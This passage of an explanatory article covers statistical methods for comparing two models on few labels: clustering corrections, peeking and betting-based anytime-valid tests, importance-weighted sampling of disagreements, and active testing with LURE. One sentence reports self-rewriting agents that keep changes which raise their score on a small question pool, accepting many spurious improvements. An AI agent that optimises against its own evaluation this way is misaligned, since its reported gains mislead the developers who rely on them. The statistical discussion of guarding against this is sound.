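If the example's 2,000 questions came from 200 documents with ten questions each, and the correlation within a document were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. This would raise the standard error from 0.8 to 1.1 points, but A's lead would still be significant.

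Larger clusters can increase the number of questions needed even more. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with about 860 questions each. The fourth-ranked model leads the fifth by 6.6 points, and 433 independent questions would be enough to detect a gap of that size. But the lead is concentrated in certain subjects. Although the correlation within subjects is only 0.036, with clusters this large it multiplies the number of questions needed by 31.5, to 13,621, which is more than the benchmark has. After this correction, Kotawala counts six of the nine pairs as unresolved instead of four.

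That count depends on how the questions are grouped. Grouping them at random brought it back to four, while grouping them by difficulty raised it to nine. Fourteen clusters is also a small number for estimating a correlation.

Whether to make the correction depends on what the new questions will be. If they will come from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, A's strength in law, for example, is a stable advantage rather than luck, and the uncorrected count of four is closer to the truth. If the 14 subjects stand in for all the subjects users might ask about, the correction is necessary. It is more clearly needed when several questions are about the same document, because new users will almost always bring new documents.

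### Looking at the results early

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to adjudicate in batches and stop as soon as the winner is clear. Doing this with an ordinary p-value is a mistake, because each look is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05 by luck, and the evaluator stops when it does. Adding more items because the p-value came out at 0.06 has the same effect. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes this habit, known as peeking, as hard to detect afterwards because articles rarely report it.

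Repeated looks at the data greatly inflate the false-positive rate. In a simulation with no true difference, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a rate of 37.6% after 100 looks at paired data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) shows that the rate approaches 100% with unlimited data and unlimited looks. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models. With a single planned look and a correction for testing many pairs at once, fewer than 4% of runs contained a false claim. With 200 looks, the exact McNemar test produced a false claim in 30% of runs.

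Checking the running total doesn't make the result less reliable if the checks can't affect when the evaluator stops labeling. For example, an evaluator who will label all 300 disagreements regardless of the total can check it as often as they like.

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever they stop. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simple one based on betting. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and goes through the disagreements in random order. Before each discordant pair, they bet a fixed fraction of the stake that A is right. If the fraction is one half, the stake grows by 50% when A is right and shrinks by 50% when B is. Ties leave the stake unchanged. The evaluator declares A better if the stake ever reaches 20.

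If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise stopping at 20 would raise the average stake above its starting value of 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however many times the evaluator checks the stake. An evaluator who doesn't know which system is better can run a second bet on B and require either stake to reach 40 instead of 20.

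The test's power depends heavily on the size of the bet. In the example, A wins 150 pairs and loses 90. Someone who bets half the stake each time ends with 1.5¹⁵⁰ × 0.5⁹⁰, or about 0.2, and may never reach 20 despite A's clear lead. Someone who bets a quarter ends with about 1,960, and will typically pass 20 after roughly 100 discordant pairs. ZayxShawn's bet of one half suits large improvements but is too large for a split of 150 to 90. Nobody knows the best fraction in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average the winnings of five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50%. In the example, that average ends at about 450.

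A test that allows stopping at any time generally needs more items than one with a fixed sample size. In simulations by Kotawala, an anytime-valid test that averages over many possible gaps needed 1.84 to 2.32 times as many on average. At that rate, the 156 adjudications become roughly 290 to 360, about as many as the pool contains. The test may still stop early if A's lead turns out to be much larger than assumed.

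Evaluators lose less statistical power if they can schedule their checks of the results in advance. Group-sequential designs, long used in clinical trials, set a slightly stricter threshold for each of a few planned checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to a leaderboard of models that handle images and text. In one setting, where a confidence interval 2.5 points wide was acceptable, this reduced computation by 80%. That saving comes from running the models on fewer items, so it doesn't imply an equal saving in labels. If the budget covers labeling every disagreement, as it does here, it is simplest to label them all and test once.

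Developers face a related problem when they judge many successive changes to a system on one small pool. ZayxShawn studied agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep any change that raises their score on 40 questions. In runs where no real improvement was available, the agents kept 13 to 21 changes each, but almost none when they used the betting test. However, the 5% limit applies to each change separately, so a developer who tries 100 useless changes should still expect to accept up to five of them.

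## If there are too many disagreements to check, which should be sampled?

Suppose the evaluator can label only 100 of the 300 disagreements. They can then only estimate the gap between the two models. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scoring What Matters* that when the missing scores could take any value, a method that always returns the exact difference between two models must score every response that doesn't cancel out. The quality of the estimate depends on which 100 disagreements the evaluator labels. When answers are simply right or wrong, it is hard to do better than choosing them at random.

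### Labeling a random 100

As before, a disagreement contributes +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if neither is. Over the 300 disagreements, the contributions average 0.2 and their variance is 240/300 − 0.2² = 0.76. The evaluator averages the 100 labeled contributions and multiplies by the disagreement rate of 0.15, so

standard error = 0.15 × √(0.76/100 × 200/299) = 0.0107, or about 1.1 points

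The factor 200/299 is there because the sample already covers a third of the disagreements, which leaves less to chance.

That is the error for this pool. For new questions, the evaluator also has to include the 0.77 points of error from having only 2,000 items. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the total is √(1.07² + 0.77²), or about 1.3 points. McNemar's test still works on the sample. A typical split of 50 to 30 gives a statistic of 5 and a p-value of about 0.025.

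If A really leads by 3 points on new questions, labeling all 300 disagreements would produce a significant result about 97% of the time, while labeling a random 100 of them would do so only about 62% of the time. Labeling 100 random items from the whole pool would be far worse, with a standard error of 3.4 points for this pool. It would take about 685 random items from the whole pool to match the 100 random disagreements.

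### Correcting an uneven sample

An evaluator may want to examine some disagreements more closely than others. Suppose 100 of the 300 disagreements are on long proofs, where B is stronger, and the other 200 are on shorter items, where A is stronger.

| Kind of disagreement | Items | A alone right | B alone right | Neither right | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long proofs | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 | −0.4 |
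| Other items | 200 | 130 | 30 | 40 | +0.5 |

The evaluator labels 50 proofs and 50 other items. On average, the proofs contribute −20 and the other items +25, so the mean over the 100 labels is 0.05. Multiplying by 0.15 gives an estimated gap of 0.75 points. This is only a quarter of the true gap, because proofs make up a third of the disagreements but half of the sample. More labels can make the estimate worse. If the evaluator also labels the remaining 50 proofs, the mean drops to −0.1 and the estimated gap to −1.5 points, which makes B look better.

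The remedy is to count each labeled item as many times as the number of items it stands for. Each of the 50 labeled proofs stands for two proofs, and each of the 50 other labeled items stands for four:

(2 × −20 + 4 × 25) / 2,000 = 60/2,000 = 3 points

The same idea works when every item has its own chance of selection. Let *N* be the size of the pool and *z* an item's contribution of +1, −1 or 0. Let *q* be the item's probability under the sampling distribution, meaning the chance that any one draw picks it. If the evaluator makes *n* independent draws, then

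estimated gap = (1/*n*) × sum over the draws of *z* / (*N* × *q*)

An item comes up with probability *q*, and the evaluator divides its contribution by *q* each time, so the two cancel. The average result of one draw is the sum over all items of *q* × *z* / (*N* × *q*), which is the sum of *z* divided by *N*, or the accuracy gap. The factor 1/(*N* × *q*) is the importance weight. When every disagreement is equally likely, *q* is 1/300 and the weight is 300/2,000, or 0.15. This is the disagreement rate, so multiplying by that rate is importance weighting with the same weight for every item.

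The correction relies on known selection probabilities. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that an algorithm that sets its own selection probabilities can calculate the right weights, because those probabilities determine exactly how biased its selection is. An evaluator who wants to oversample proofs should therefore fix the probabilities first, use a random number generator to choose the items, and record both the probabilities and the items chosen.

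### Which items need a chance of selection

Weights can't make up for items that had no chance of being chosen. If the evaluator skips the long proofs because they take too much time to grade, the estimate averages 5 points instead of 3, and reweighting the other 200 items can't recover the proofs' contribution. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) states the usual rule that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any way of choosing items, as long as every item has a nonzero probability of being chosen.

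This rule is stricter than necessary for measuring the gap between two systems. An item on which they agree contributes zero to the gap, so the evaluator loses nothing by never sampling it. Every item on which the two systems' scores could differ must have a positive chance of selection, a requirement often called the support condition. In the example, those items are all 300 disagreements, including the 60 on which both systems turn out to be wrong.

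### Two versions of the weighted average

The formula above is unbiased at any sample size. A common alternative, the self-normalised estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of draws. Sawade and colleagues, discussed earlier, use this version. It is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer as the sample grows, but it may be biased at finite sample sizes.

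The bias arises because, with only one label, dividing the weighted contribution by its own weight cancels the weight, leaving the same estimate as if the evaluator had used no weights. If each draw is equally likely to be a proof or another item, the one-label estimate averages 0.75 points, which is 2.25 points too low. With 100 draws, the bias is about 0.02 points, far less than the standard error.

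In exchange, the self-normalised version can have lower variance. Suppose A were right and B wrong on every disagreement. The exactly unbiased estimate would still vary with the number of proofs in the sample, because proofs carry a smaller weight, while the self-normalised estimate would be right every time. If the evaluator fixes the split in advance at 50 proofs and 50 other items, the weights always have the same sum and the two versions give the same estimate.

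If the sample contains only disagreements, the self-normalised version gives the gap among the disagreements, so the evaluator still has to multiply that gap by *d*.

### The most powerful way to sample

Any valid sampling distribution gives the right answer on average, so the evaluator can choose the one with the lowest variance. Sawade and colleagues worked out which distribution gives the most power to a test of the gap between the systems. In a large sample, power depends only on the size of the true gap relative to the standard error of its estimate. The true gap is fixed, so minimising the variance of the estimate maximises power.

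For one item, let *c* be the average of (*z* − gap)² over the labels the item might turn out to have. The variance of the self-normalised estimate is then proportional to the sum of *c*/*q* over all items. Raising one item's *q* reduces its own term but takes probability away from other items. At the best distribution, shifting a little probability from one item to another makes no difference, which happens when *c*/*q*² is the same for every item. This gives their theorem:

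best *q* is proportional to √(average of (*z* − gap)²)

The result holds for large samples and a gap other than zero. It also depends on the labels and the gap, which the evaluator doesn't know. Sawade and colleagues replace the unknown labels with the average of the probabilities the two models assign to each answer, and they calculate a predicted gap from these averages. If these guesses are poor, the evaluator needs more labels, but the estimate is still valid because its weights are based on the sampling probabilities actually used.

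In a pool of yes-or-no questions with a predicted gap of 3 points, *z* is zero for an agreed item and the square root is 0.03. For a disagreement, *z* is +1 or −1, and the square root lies between 0.97 and 1.03 whatever the models' probabilities are. The best distribution is therefore almost the same as choosing disagreements at random. If the evaluator treats every answer as equally likely, both models have the same expected error, so the predicted gap is zero. Agreed items are then never selected, and all disagreements have the same chance of selection.

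The self-normalised version gives agreed items a small probability because it uses the sample to estimate how common disagreements are. An evaluator who has run both systems on the whole pool already knows this. Repeating the derivation for the exactly unbiased version removes the gap from the formula, so the best *q* is proportional to the square root of the chance that exactly one system is right. For yes-or-no questions, that chance is 1 on every disagreement and 0 on every agreed item, so uniform sampling of the disagreements is optimal among methods that draw items independently and use the unbiased estimate.

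When questions have many possible answers, some disagreements are more likely than others to be discordant pairs, in which exactly one system is right. These should have a higher chance of being sampled. But even identifying and leaving out all 60 items on which both systems are wrong would save only about a fifth of the labels.

Sampling some disagreements more often than others helps more when scores are graded rather than simply right or wrong. Two models that predict house prices, for example, will differ slightly on almost every house, and a large difference matters more than a small one. Sawade and colleagues derived two rules for squared error. If the true value is likely to be close to one of the two predictions, a case's chance of selection should be proportional to the square of the difference between them. If the true value could be almost anything, the chance should be proportional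 to the difference itself. A case where the predictions are 10 units apart would be 25 times as likely to be chosen as one where they are 2 apart under the first rule, and 5 times as likely under the second.

### Sawade and colleagues' experiments

Sawade and colleagues tested the method on two classification tasks, spam filtering and object recognition, and two regression tasks, one using the Abalone data and the other on inverse dynamics. The datasets had between 4,109 and 169,612 items. The spam filters differed in how recent their training data were, and the regression models differed in their mathematical form. In each of 5,000 repetitions, the researchers used each method to select a limited number of items to label and pick a winner, which they compared with the winner on the full pool.

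With two models, their method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than a random sample of the pool to choose equally well. But it was only marginally better than the simpler rules, which were to sample the disagreements uniformly for classification and to use the plain or squared difference between predictions for regression. The size of the saving is as expected. Sawade and colleagues point out that when disagreements are sampled uniformly, the number of labels needed is proportional to the disagreement rate, so a rate of 15% saves about 85% of the labels. Almost all of the benefit comes from leaving out the items on which the models agree, rather than from choosing cleverly among the rest.

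A method designed to find differences might find some that don't exist. To check this, the researchers made two regression models equally good by swapping their predictions on each sampled item with probability one half. The share of false positives stayed below the chosen threshold, and with small samples the test was slightly too conservative. The method also had much more power than random sampling. On the Abalone data with 800 labels, it reached significance at the 0.001 level more often than random sampling did at the 0.1 level.

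They ran these checks only for regression. There is less to doubt for classification, because the simple rule there is an ordinary test on a random sample of the disagreements. They also tried stopping as soon as the p-value was low enough, and their method then used the fewest labels and chose the wrong model least often. That is good evidence that their method beats the alternatives, but an evaluator who uses this stopping rule with an ordinary p-value runs into the peeking problem.

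### Where the idea came from

Labeling only disagreements began as a way to train classifiers, rather than to compare finished ones. In active learning, a program chooses which of its training examples to have labeled. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) traces the disagreement-based approach to a 1994 algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. The algorithm goes through the unlabeled examples in order, keeping every classifier that fits the labels so far. It has an example labeled only if at least two of the remaining classifiers disagree about it.

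This works if one of the classifiers is perfect, because a single mistake then rules a classifier out. If the labels are noisy or no classifier is perfect, it can discard the best one. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) introduced an algorithm called A² that solves this problem. A² samples at random from the region where at least two remaining classifiers disagree, and calculates lower and upper bounds on each classifier's error rate there. It drops a classifier only when that classifier's lower bound is above another's upper bound. The region shrinks as classifiers are dropped, which concentrates later samples on the remaining disagreements.

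The proof that A² works splits each classifier's error rate into two parts:

error rate = error on disagreements × *d* + error on agreed items × (1 − *d*)

The second part is the same for all the remaining classifiers, so it cancels out, as it does in the comparison of A and B. Balcan and colleagues pointed out that choosing a nearly optimal classifier can therefore take fewer labels than measuring how good it is, which they found almost contradictory.

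*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) added the weights, in a method called IWAL. Examples arrive one at a time, and IWAL labels each with probability *p* and gives those it labels a weight of 1/*p*. It sets *p* to the largest difference in loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, that any two remaining classifiers could have on that example. With two classifiers and right-or-wrong scoring, *p* is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so IWAL labels every disagreement it meets and nothing else. This is why Sawade and colleagues treat A², IWAL and their own simple rule as the same method for two classifiers.

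This choice of *p* also limits the effect of large weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe controlling the weights as the biggest challenge in this kind of sampling. If the losses on an example can differ by at most 0.2, the program labels it with probability 0.2 and gives it a weight of 5 if it is labeled, so the example contributes at most 1 to the weighted difference. Their guarantee for the difference between two classifiers therefore holds even if some probabilities are zero, but their guarantee for each classifier's own error rate requires a minimum probability for every example.

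Hanneke notes that researchers call this family of methods "mellow" because they avoid requesting labels they can infer but don't seek out especially informative ones. This can waste labels when training a classifier, since some labels may eliminate many more candidates than others. When comparing two finished systems, there is little basis for ranking the cases, because each discordant pair moves the score by one.

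### When weights become a problem

Importance weights remove bias but can add a lot of variance. Suppose the evaluator uses 95 of the 100 labels on long proofs and 5 on the other 200 disagreements. Each of those five labeled cases then represents 40 disagreements, and if B wins one of them instead of A, the estimated gap falls by 4 points. The table compares this with other ways of allocating 100 labels.

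| What the evaluator labels | Average estimate | Standard error for this pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random items from the whole pool | 3 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 random disagreements | 3 points | 1.1 points |
| 33 proofs and 67 other disagreements, weighted | 3 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 proofs and 50 other disagreements, weighted | 3 points | 1.0 points |
| 95 proofs and 5 other disagreements, weighted | 3 points | 3.3 points |
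| 50 proofs and 50 other disagreements, unweighted | 0.75 points | 0.9 points |

The unweighted estimate in the last row looks as precise as the best of the others, because a standard error doesn't include bias. The 95-to-5 split is unbiased but nearly as imprecise as ignoring the disagreements and sampling the whole pool.

The best row uses stratified sampling, which splits the labels in proportion to the size of each group. It beats a random 100 because the number of proofs in the sample no longer depends on chance. It saves about as many labels as knowing exactly which 60 items both systems get wrong, and the evaluator needs only a guess about which kinds of item favour which system. A bad guess does little harm, because if the two groups turn out to be alike, the result is about as precise as one from a random sample.

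Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem of large weights in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, when estimating the accuracy of a single language model. They used a weaker model to predict which questions would be hard for the main model, and gave those questions a higher chance of selection. Weighting each question individually was no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. When the weaker model was confident about a question that was hard for the main model, that question had a low chance of selection and a very large weight if selected.

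They did better by sorting the questions into five groups by the weaker model's uncertainty and sampling at random within each group, so that all questions in a group had the same weight. This estimate is unbiased for any grouping, as long as every group gets at least one label. It needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling. That reduction is useful, but an evaluator comparing two similar systems saves many more labels by skipping the questions on which the systems agree.

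### Tests on language models

Later studies tried to choose informative items for comparing language models, mostly without weights. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) argue in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* that grading a random subset, the usual practice, is an inefficient way to compare text-generating models. For summaries, skipping items where the models agree saves little because two models rarely write the same summary, so the evaluator has to decide which differences matter.

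*Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called DiffUse on 666 pairs of models and six summarisation and question-answering tasks. DiffUse converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one model's list from the other's. It groups these differences into as many clusters as there are labels available, and selects the item closest to the centre of each cluster for labelling. A version that adjusts the number of labels as it goes needed up to 75% fewer than random sampling. The labels came from automatic scores rather than people, so it is unclear how much work the method would save human evaluators.

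DiffUse picks the winner more reliably because its sample is biased towards large differences. Small differences tend to fall into one large cluster, often with more than half of all items, and only one item from that cluster is labelled. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that large differences are more likely to favour the model that is better overall, so the method exaggerates the winner's lead, especially with few labels. They also say that it gives no statistical guarantee for any particular comparison.

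Correcting the bias with weights would be hard. If each label were multiplied by the size of its cluster, one label would determine more than half of the result, and the item at the centre of a cluster isn't a random choice from it. The bias could also work against the better system. If B is stronger on the long proofs and its outputs differ most from A's there, a method that favours large differences would mostly sample those proofs, and might name B the winner even if A is better overall. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that this was uncommon on their tasks, but an evaluator can't tell beforehand whether a new task will be similar.

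*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of Sawade and colleagues' method on 23 datasets. The adapted version generally found the best model more slowly than the paper's own method, which updates its choice of items after each label. It also usually did worse than a simple rule that starts with the items on which the models' outputs are least alike. This is only weak evidence about the original method, because the test involved choosing among many models and used the similarity of their outputs to estimate how often each was wrong. The test also ranked the models by their plain average score on the chosen items, without the weights that keep the comparison fair when some items are more likely to be sampled than others.

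## How does active testing choose what to label, and does it work for comparing two systems?

Active testing chooses labels one at a time, using a model's predictions about the unlabeled items to decide which one to label next. Researchers developed it to measure a single system's performance, but it needs only a small change to measure the gap between two systems. When answers are simply right or wrong, it is barely better than labeling a random sample of the disagreements. It helps more when answers are scored on a scale.

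### The basic cycle

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a system's average loss. If the system is right on 95% of the pool, all of its loss comes from the other 5%, and most labels on a random sample only confirm that an answer was right. The evaluator would rather label the cases the system gets wrong, but can't identify them without labels.

A surrogate model provides guesses instead. For every unchecked item, it gives each possible answer a probability of being the right one. If the system answered 12 and the surrogate gives 12 a probability of 0.7, the system has an estimated 30% chance of being wrong. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, built a procedure around such guesses:

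1. Train the surrogate on any labeled data available.
2. Calculate the expected loss on each unlabeled item, and give items with a higher expected loss a higher chance of selection.
3. Draw one item at random with these probabilities, and record the probability it had.
4. Pay for its label and score the system's answer.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label included, and return to step 2.

The choice of which item to label has to be random. An evaluator who always picked the item with the highest expected loss would overestimate the system's loss and have no selection probabilities to correct the estimate with.

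*Active Risk Estimation*, by Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, had already proposed sampling by expected loss for a single model in 2010, but its sampling distribution was fixed and it could draw the same item twice. The 2021 procedure uses each new label to update its sampling distribution and never selects an item that has already been labeled.

Active testing also differs from active learning, which uses labels to train a model. Labeling an item whose right answer is nearly random helps little in training, because no amount of training will make the answer predictable. Testing can't ignore such items, since the system will often get them wrong and those errors count.

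### Weights for a shrinking pool

Dividing each result by its selection probability removes the bias when every draw is independent, but not when labeled items leave the pool. The weighted second draw then estimates the total loss without the first item, so averaging it with the first draw gives a result that is too low.

*On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) solved this by adding the known losses back. After each draw, the evaluator can estimate the pool's total loss by adding the losses from earlier draws to the new item's loss divided by its selection probability. Each of these running estimates is right on average, so their average is too. But an item drawn early appears in all the later estimates, which gives it too much influence. With four items, two labels and purely random selection, the first item drawn would get a weight of 1.25 and the second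 0.75, even though they should count equally.

Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, evens this out by counting the later running estimates more. If *N* is the size of the pool, *M* the number of labels, *m* the position of a draw (first, second and so on) and *q* the probability that this draw had of picking the item it picked, then

LURE estimate = (1/*M*) × sum over the draws of *v* × loss

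*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

The term *N* − *m* + 1 is the number of items still unlabeled before the draw. If they all had the same chance of being drawn, *q* would be 1 divided by that number, the last bracket would be 0, and the weight would be 1, so LURE would be the ordinary average. Doubling an item's chance makes the bracket −1/2, which lowers the weight, while halving it makes the bracket +1, which raises the weight.

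The fraction (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) sets how much of this correction to apply. It is 1 for the last draw and smaller for earlier ones, because the running estimates after an early draw already include that item at its true value. When nearly the whole pool is labeled, the fraction is close to 0 for most draws and their weights are close to 1, as they should be because little is left to estimate.

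### Four items by hand

Suppose a system is wrong only on item 1 in a pool of four, so its true error rate is 25%. The evaluator can label only two items. Based on the surrogate's guesses, item 1 has a one-half chance of being drawn first, and each other item has a one-sixth chance. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out retraining the surrogate, so after the first draw the remaining probabilities only scale up to add to 1.

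If item 1 is drawn first, its weight is 1 + 2/3 × (1/(4 × 1/2) − 1) = 2/3. The other item drawn has no loss, so the estimate is half of 2/3, or 33.3%. If another item is drawn first, item 1 has a 3/5 chance of being drawn second, and its weight is then 1 + 2/2 × (1/(3 × 3/5) − 1) = 5/9.

| What happens | Probability | Weight of item 1 | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 comes first | 50% | 2/3 | 33.3% |
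| Item 1 comes second | 30% | 5/9 | 27.8% |
| Item 1 doesn't come up | 20% | – | 0% |

The average is 0.5 × 33.3 + 0.3 × 27.8 + 0.2 × 0, which is exactly 25%. Without weights, the evaluator would report 50% in four runs out of five and 0% in the other, for an average of 40%. With ordinary importance weights and no correction for the shrinking pool, the average would be 18.75%.

LURE's standard error here is about 13 points, compared with 25 points for two items chosen uniformly at random, because the surrogate gave the highest probability to the item the system got wrong. Suppose the system is wrong on item 4 instead and the surrogate's probabilities are the same. The evaluator now misses the error in 60% of runs and otherwise reports 50%, 67% or 83%, depending on the order of the draws. The estimates still average 25%, but their standard error is about 32 points, which is worse than uniform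 random selection.

### What the proofs cover

Farquhar and colleagues proved that LURE is unbiased however bad the surrogate is, provided that every unlabeled item has some chance of being chosen next. The choice may depend on the labels seen so far, but not on those still unseen. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the pool and the number of labels grow together, if no item's chance gets too small. If the evaluator can never draw certain items, the estimate falls short by exactly the total loss on those items divided by the size of the pool.

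Low variance has no such guarantee. If the loss is never negative, sampling items in exact proportion to their true losses would make LURE exact after one label. In the example, the evaluator would always pick item 1 and give it a weight of 1/2, which produces an estimate of 25%. An evaluator who knew the true losses would not need labels, so in practice the variance depends on how closely the surrogate's predictions follow those losses.

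The benefit of active testing also depends on how the evaluator turns the surrogate's loss estimates into sampling probabilities. Kossen and colleagues sampled in proportion to the expected loss. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) argues for the square root of the expected squared loss, because variance depends on squared losses. The choice makes a big difference when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose half of a large pool has a 1% chance of an error, the other half has a 25% chance, and the surrogate estimates both correctly. Sampling in proportion to the square roots, 0.1 and 0.5, lowers the variance by about 35% compared with random selection. Sampling in proportion to the chances doesn't lower it at all, because the rare errors in the 1% half then carry very large weights.

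### The first experiments

In 2021, Kossen and colleagues tested their procedure on image classifiers of the time and on small artificial datasets. On one artificial dataset, five actively chosen labels gave as small a standard error as 40 random ones, nearly the whole test set.

They then trained classifiers on only 250 images, to make errors hard to predict, and tried several surrogates. Using the classifier as its own surrogate took little computation, but on pictures of clothing it did worse than random selection. A classifier used this way underestimates the error on its own confident mistakes, so they are rarely selected. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, worked best on these pictures because it made different mistakes, even though it was no more accurate.

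For classifiers trained on 50,000 images, the surrogate was a group of similar networks trained separately. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on the two easier datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories. Kossen and colleagues also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, to stop a bad guess from producing a very large weight.

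These savings may look somewhat better than they are, because they are based on the median squared error over many runs. Sampling methods with uneven weights tend to fail by producing huge errors in a small number of runs, which barely affect the median.

### Letting the surrogate fill in the losses

A year later, much the same team proposed giving up unbiasedness. In *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022), the evaluator uses the surrogate to predict the loss on every item in the pool and reports the average prediction. The evaluator uses the labels only to improve the surrogate.

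This removes the weights and the problems they cause. Under LURE, an early label keeps the weight it got from a poorly informed guess, whereas retraining the surrogate revises its predictions for the whole pool. The evaluator can also pick items without randomness. The paper's selection rule, XWED, favors items where more data would change the surrogate's predictions and where that change would affect the estimated loss.

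One test used a handwritten-digit classifier trained without sevens and a pool of 60,000 digits that included them. The surrogate's initial training data also had no sevens. The new method had lower error than both LURE and random selection, as long as it used XWED. LURE's error sometimes jumped when the evaluator drew an ambiguous or mislabeled digit that the classifier had been expected to get right.

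In another test, on three sets of images, the new method beat LURE without using any test labels. The surrogates had been trained on 40,000 images of the same kind, and up to 50 more labels made no noticeable difference to them. The estimate therefore relied entirely on the assumption that the test images were like the training images. When Kossen and colleagues tried going without test labels on the digits with the missing sevens, the method did badly.

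### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label is impractical for a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labeled examples in the surrogate's prompt, ran it once on each item in the pool, and used those predictions throughout. New labels then change the sampling distribution only by removing the items already labeled.

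They used this to measure the log loss of versions of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, on tasks such as telling positive from negative film reviews and detecting hate speech. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Across four datasets, four versions of the target model, two surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with random selection was 32%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the method would need about a third fewer labels to match random selection.

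The surrogate could be ten times smaller than the model under test. It could even replace that model when choosing items to label, so the evaluator had to run the larger model only on the chosen items. Finding disagreements, however, still requires running both systems on the whole pool.

On the film reviews, the larger surrogate did badly at measuring a model of its own size. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. They examined 136 reviews where the model under test assigned the recorded label a probability below about 5%, and found that two-thirds of those labels were wrong. When the surrogate and the model are both confident in the correct answer for a mislabeled review, its expected loss is low, so it has a small chance of being selected. If it is selected, the wrong label produces a large loss with a large weight. Removing those 136 reviews from a pool of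 10,000 solved the problem.

Using the surrogate to estimate the losses worked much worse here than on images. It did well in one setting, on hate speech, but otherwise had clearly higher error than LURE. A model prompted with a few examples is a crude surrogate, and with this method its errors go directly into the estimate.

In more recent tests, LURE's precision varied greatly between datasets. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues ran it 1,000 times with 500 labels on each of several datasets. On a set of metabolic networks, its median squared error was about 29 times smaller than random selection's. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, its error was nearly twice as large as random selection's. They suggest that the surrogates for image data predicted losses poorly.

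Evaluators who run the procedure only once need a margin of error to tell whether it is working. Berrada and colleagues calculated one by resampling the weighted losses, but this wrongly treats the draws as independent. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derived a confidence interval that accounts for the dependence and is valid in large samples. But their 90% intervals for LURE contained the true value 89% of the time on the metabolic networks and only 68% on CIFAR-10. When the surrogate is poor, 500 labels may be too few for the intervals to be reliable.

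### From one system's loss to the gap between two

To compare A and B, the evaluator replaces the loss in LURE with *z*, each item's contribution of +1, −1 or 0 to the accuracy gap. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues proved that LURE is unbiased for any number attached to an item, positive or negative, so the estimate of the gap is unbiased. They also showed that it is best to draw the next item with probability proportional to the absolute value of its number. For the accuracy gap, this absolute value is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for everything else.

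The agreed items therefore get no labels, which is safe because they add nothing to the gap.

An evaluator who samples only from the disagreements should still set *N* to the number of disagreements, not the number of items in the full test set. Suppose they sample the 300 disagreements at random but set *N* to 2,000, the full number of items. With 100 labels, the weights fall from 0.19 for the first draw to 0.11 for the last, although every disagreement had the same chance of being drawn. Even with all 300 disagreements labeled, when the evaluator knows the exact gap, the estimate would depend on the order of the draws and have a standard error of 0.4 points. Setting *N* to 300 and multiplying the result by the disagreement rate of 0.15 fixes this. All the weights are then 1, and the estimate is exact once all 300 are labeled.

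A surrogate can improve on this only by predicting which disagreements both systems get wrong. It can't help with yes-or-no questions, because one system must be right whenever the two disagree. In the example, a perfect surrogate would leave out all 60 disagreements where both systems are wrong, and 100 labels would then give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 1.1.

A realistic surrogate helps far less. Suppose it can split the disagreements into two halves, with both systems wrong on 10% of items in the first and 30% in the second. The best sampling probabilities are proportional to √0.9 and √0.7, so the evaluator should sample items in the first half only 13% more often than items in the second. This reduces the variance by about 0.4%, which saves less than one label in 100.

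Even a perfect surrogate leaves some error because *z* can be positive or negative. When all the losses have the same sign, ideal sampling makes every draw give the same estimate. In a comparison, drawing an item where A is right raises the estimate and drawing one where B is right lowers it, however good the sampling probabilities are. Knowing which system is likely to be right doesn't help the evaluator choose items for LURE, because +1 and −1 have the same absolute value. The evaluator has to build that knowledge into the estimate, for example by sampling separately from groups of items that favour different systems, or by subtracting a prediction from each result, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do.

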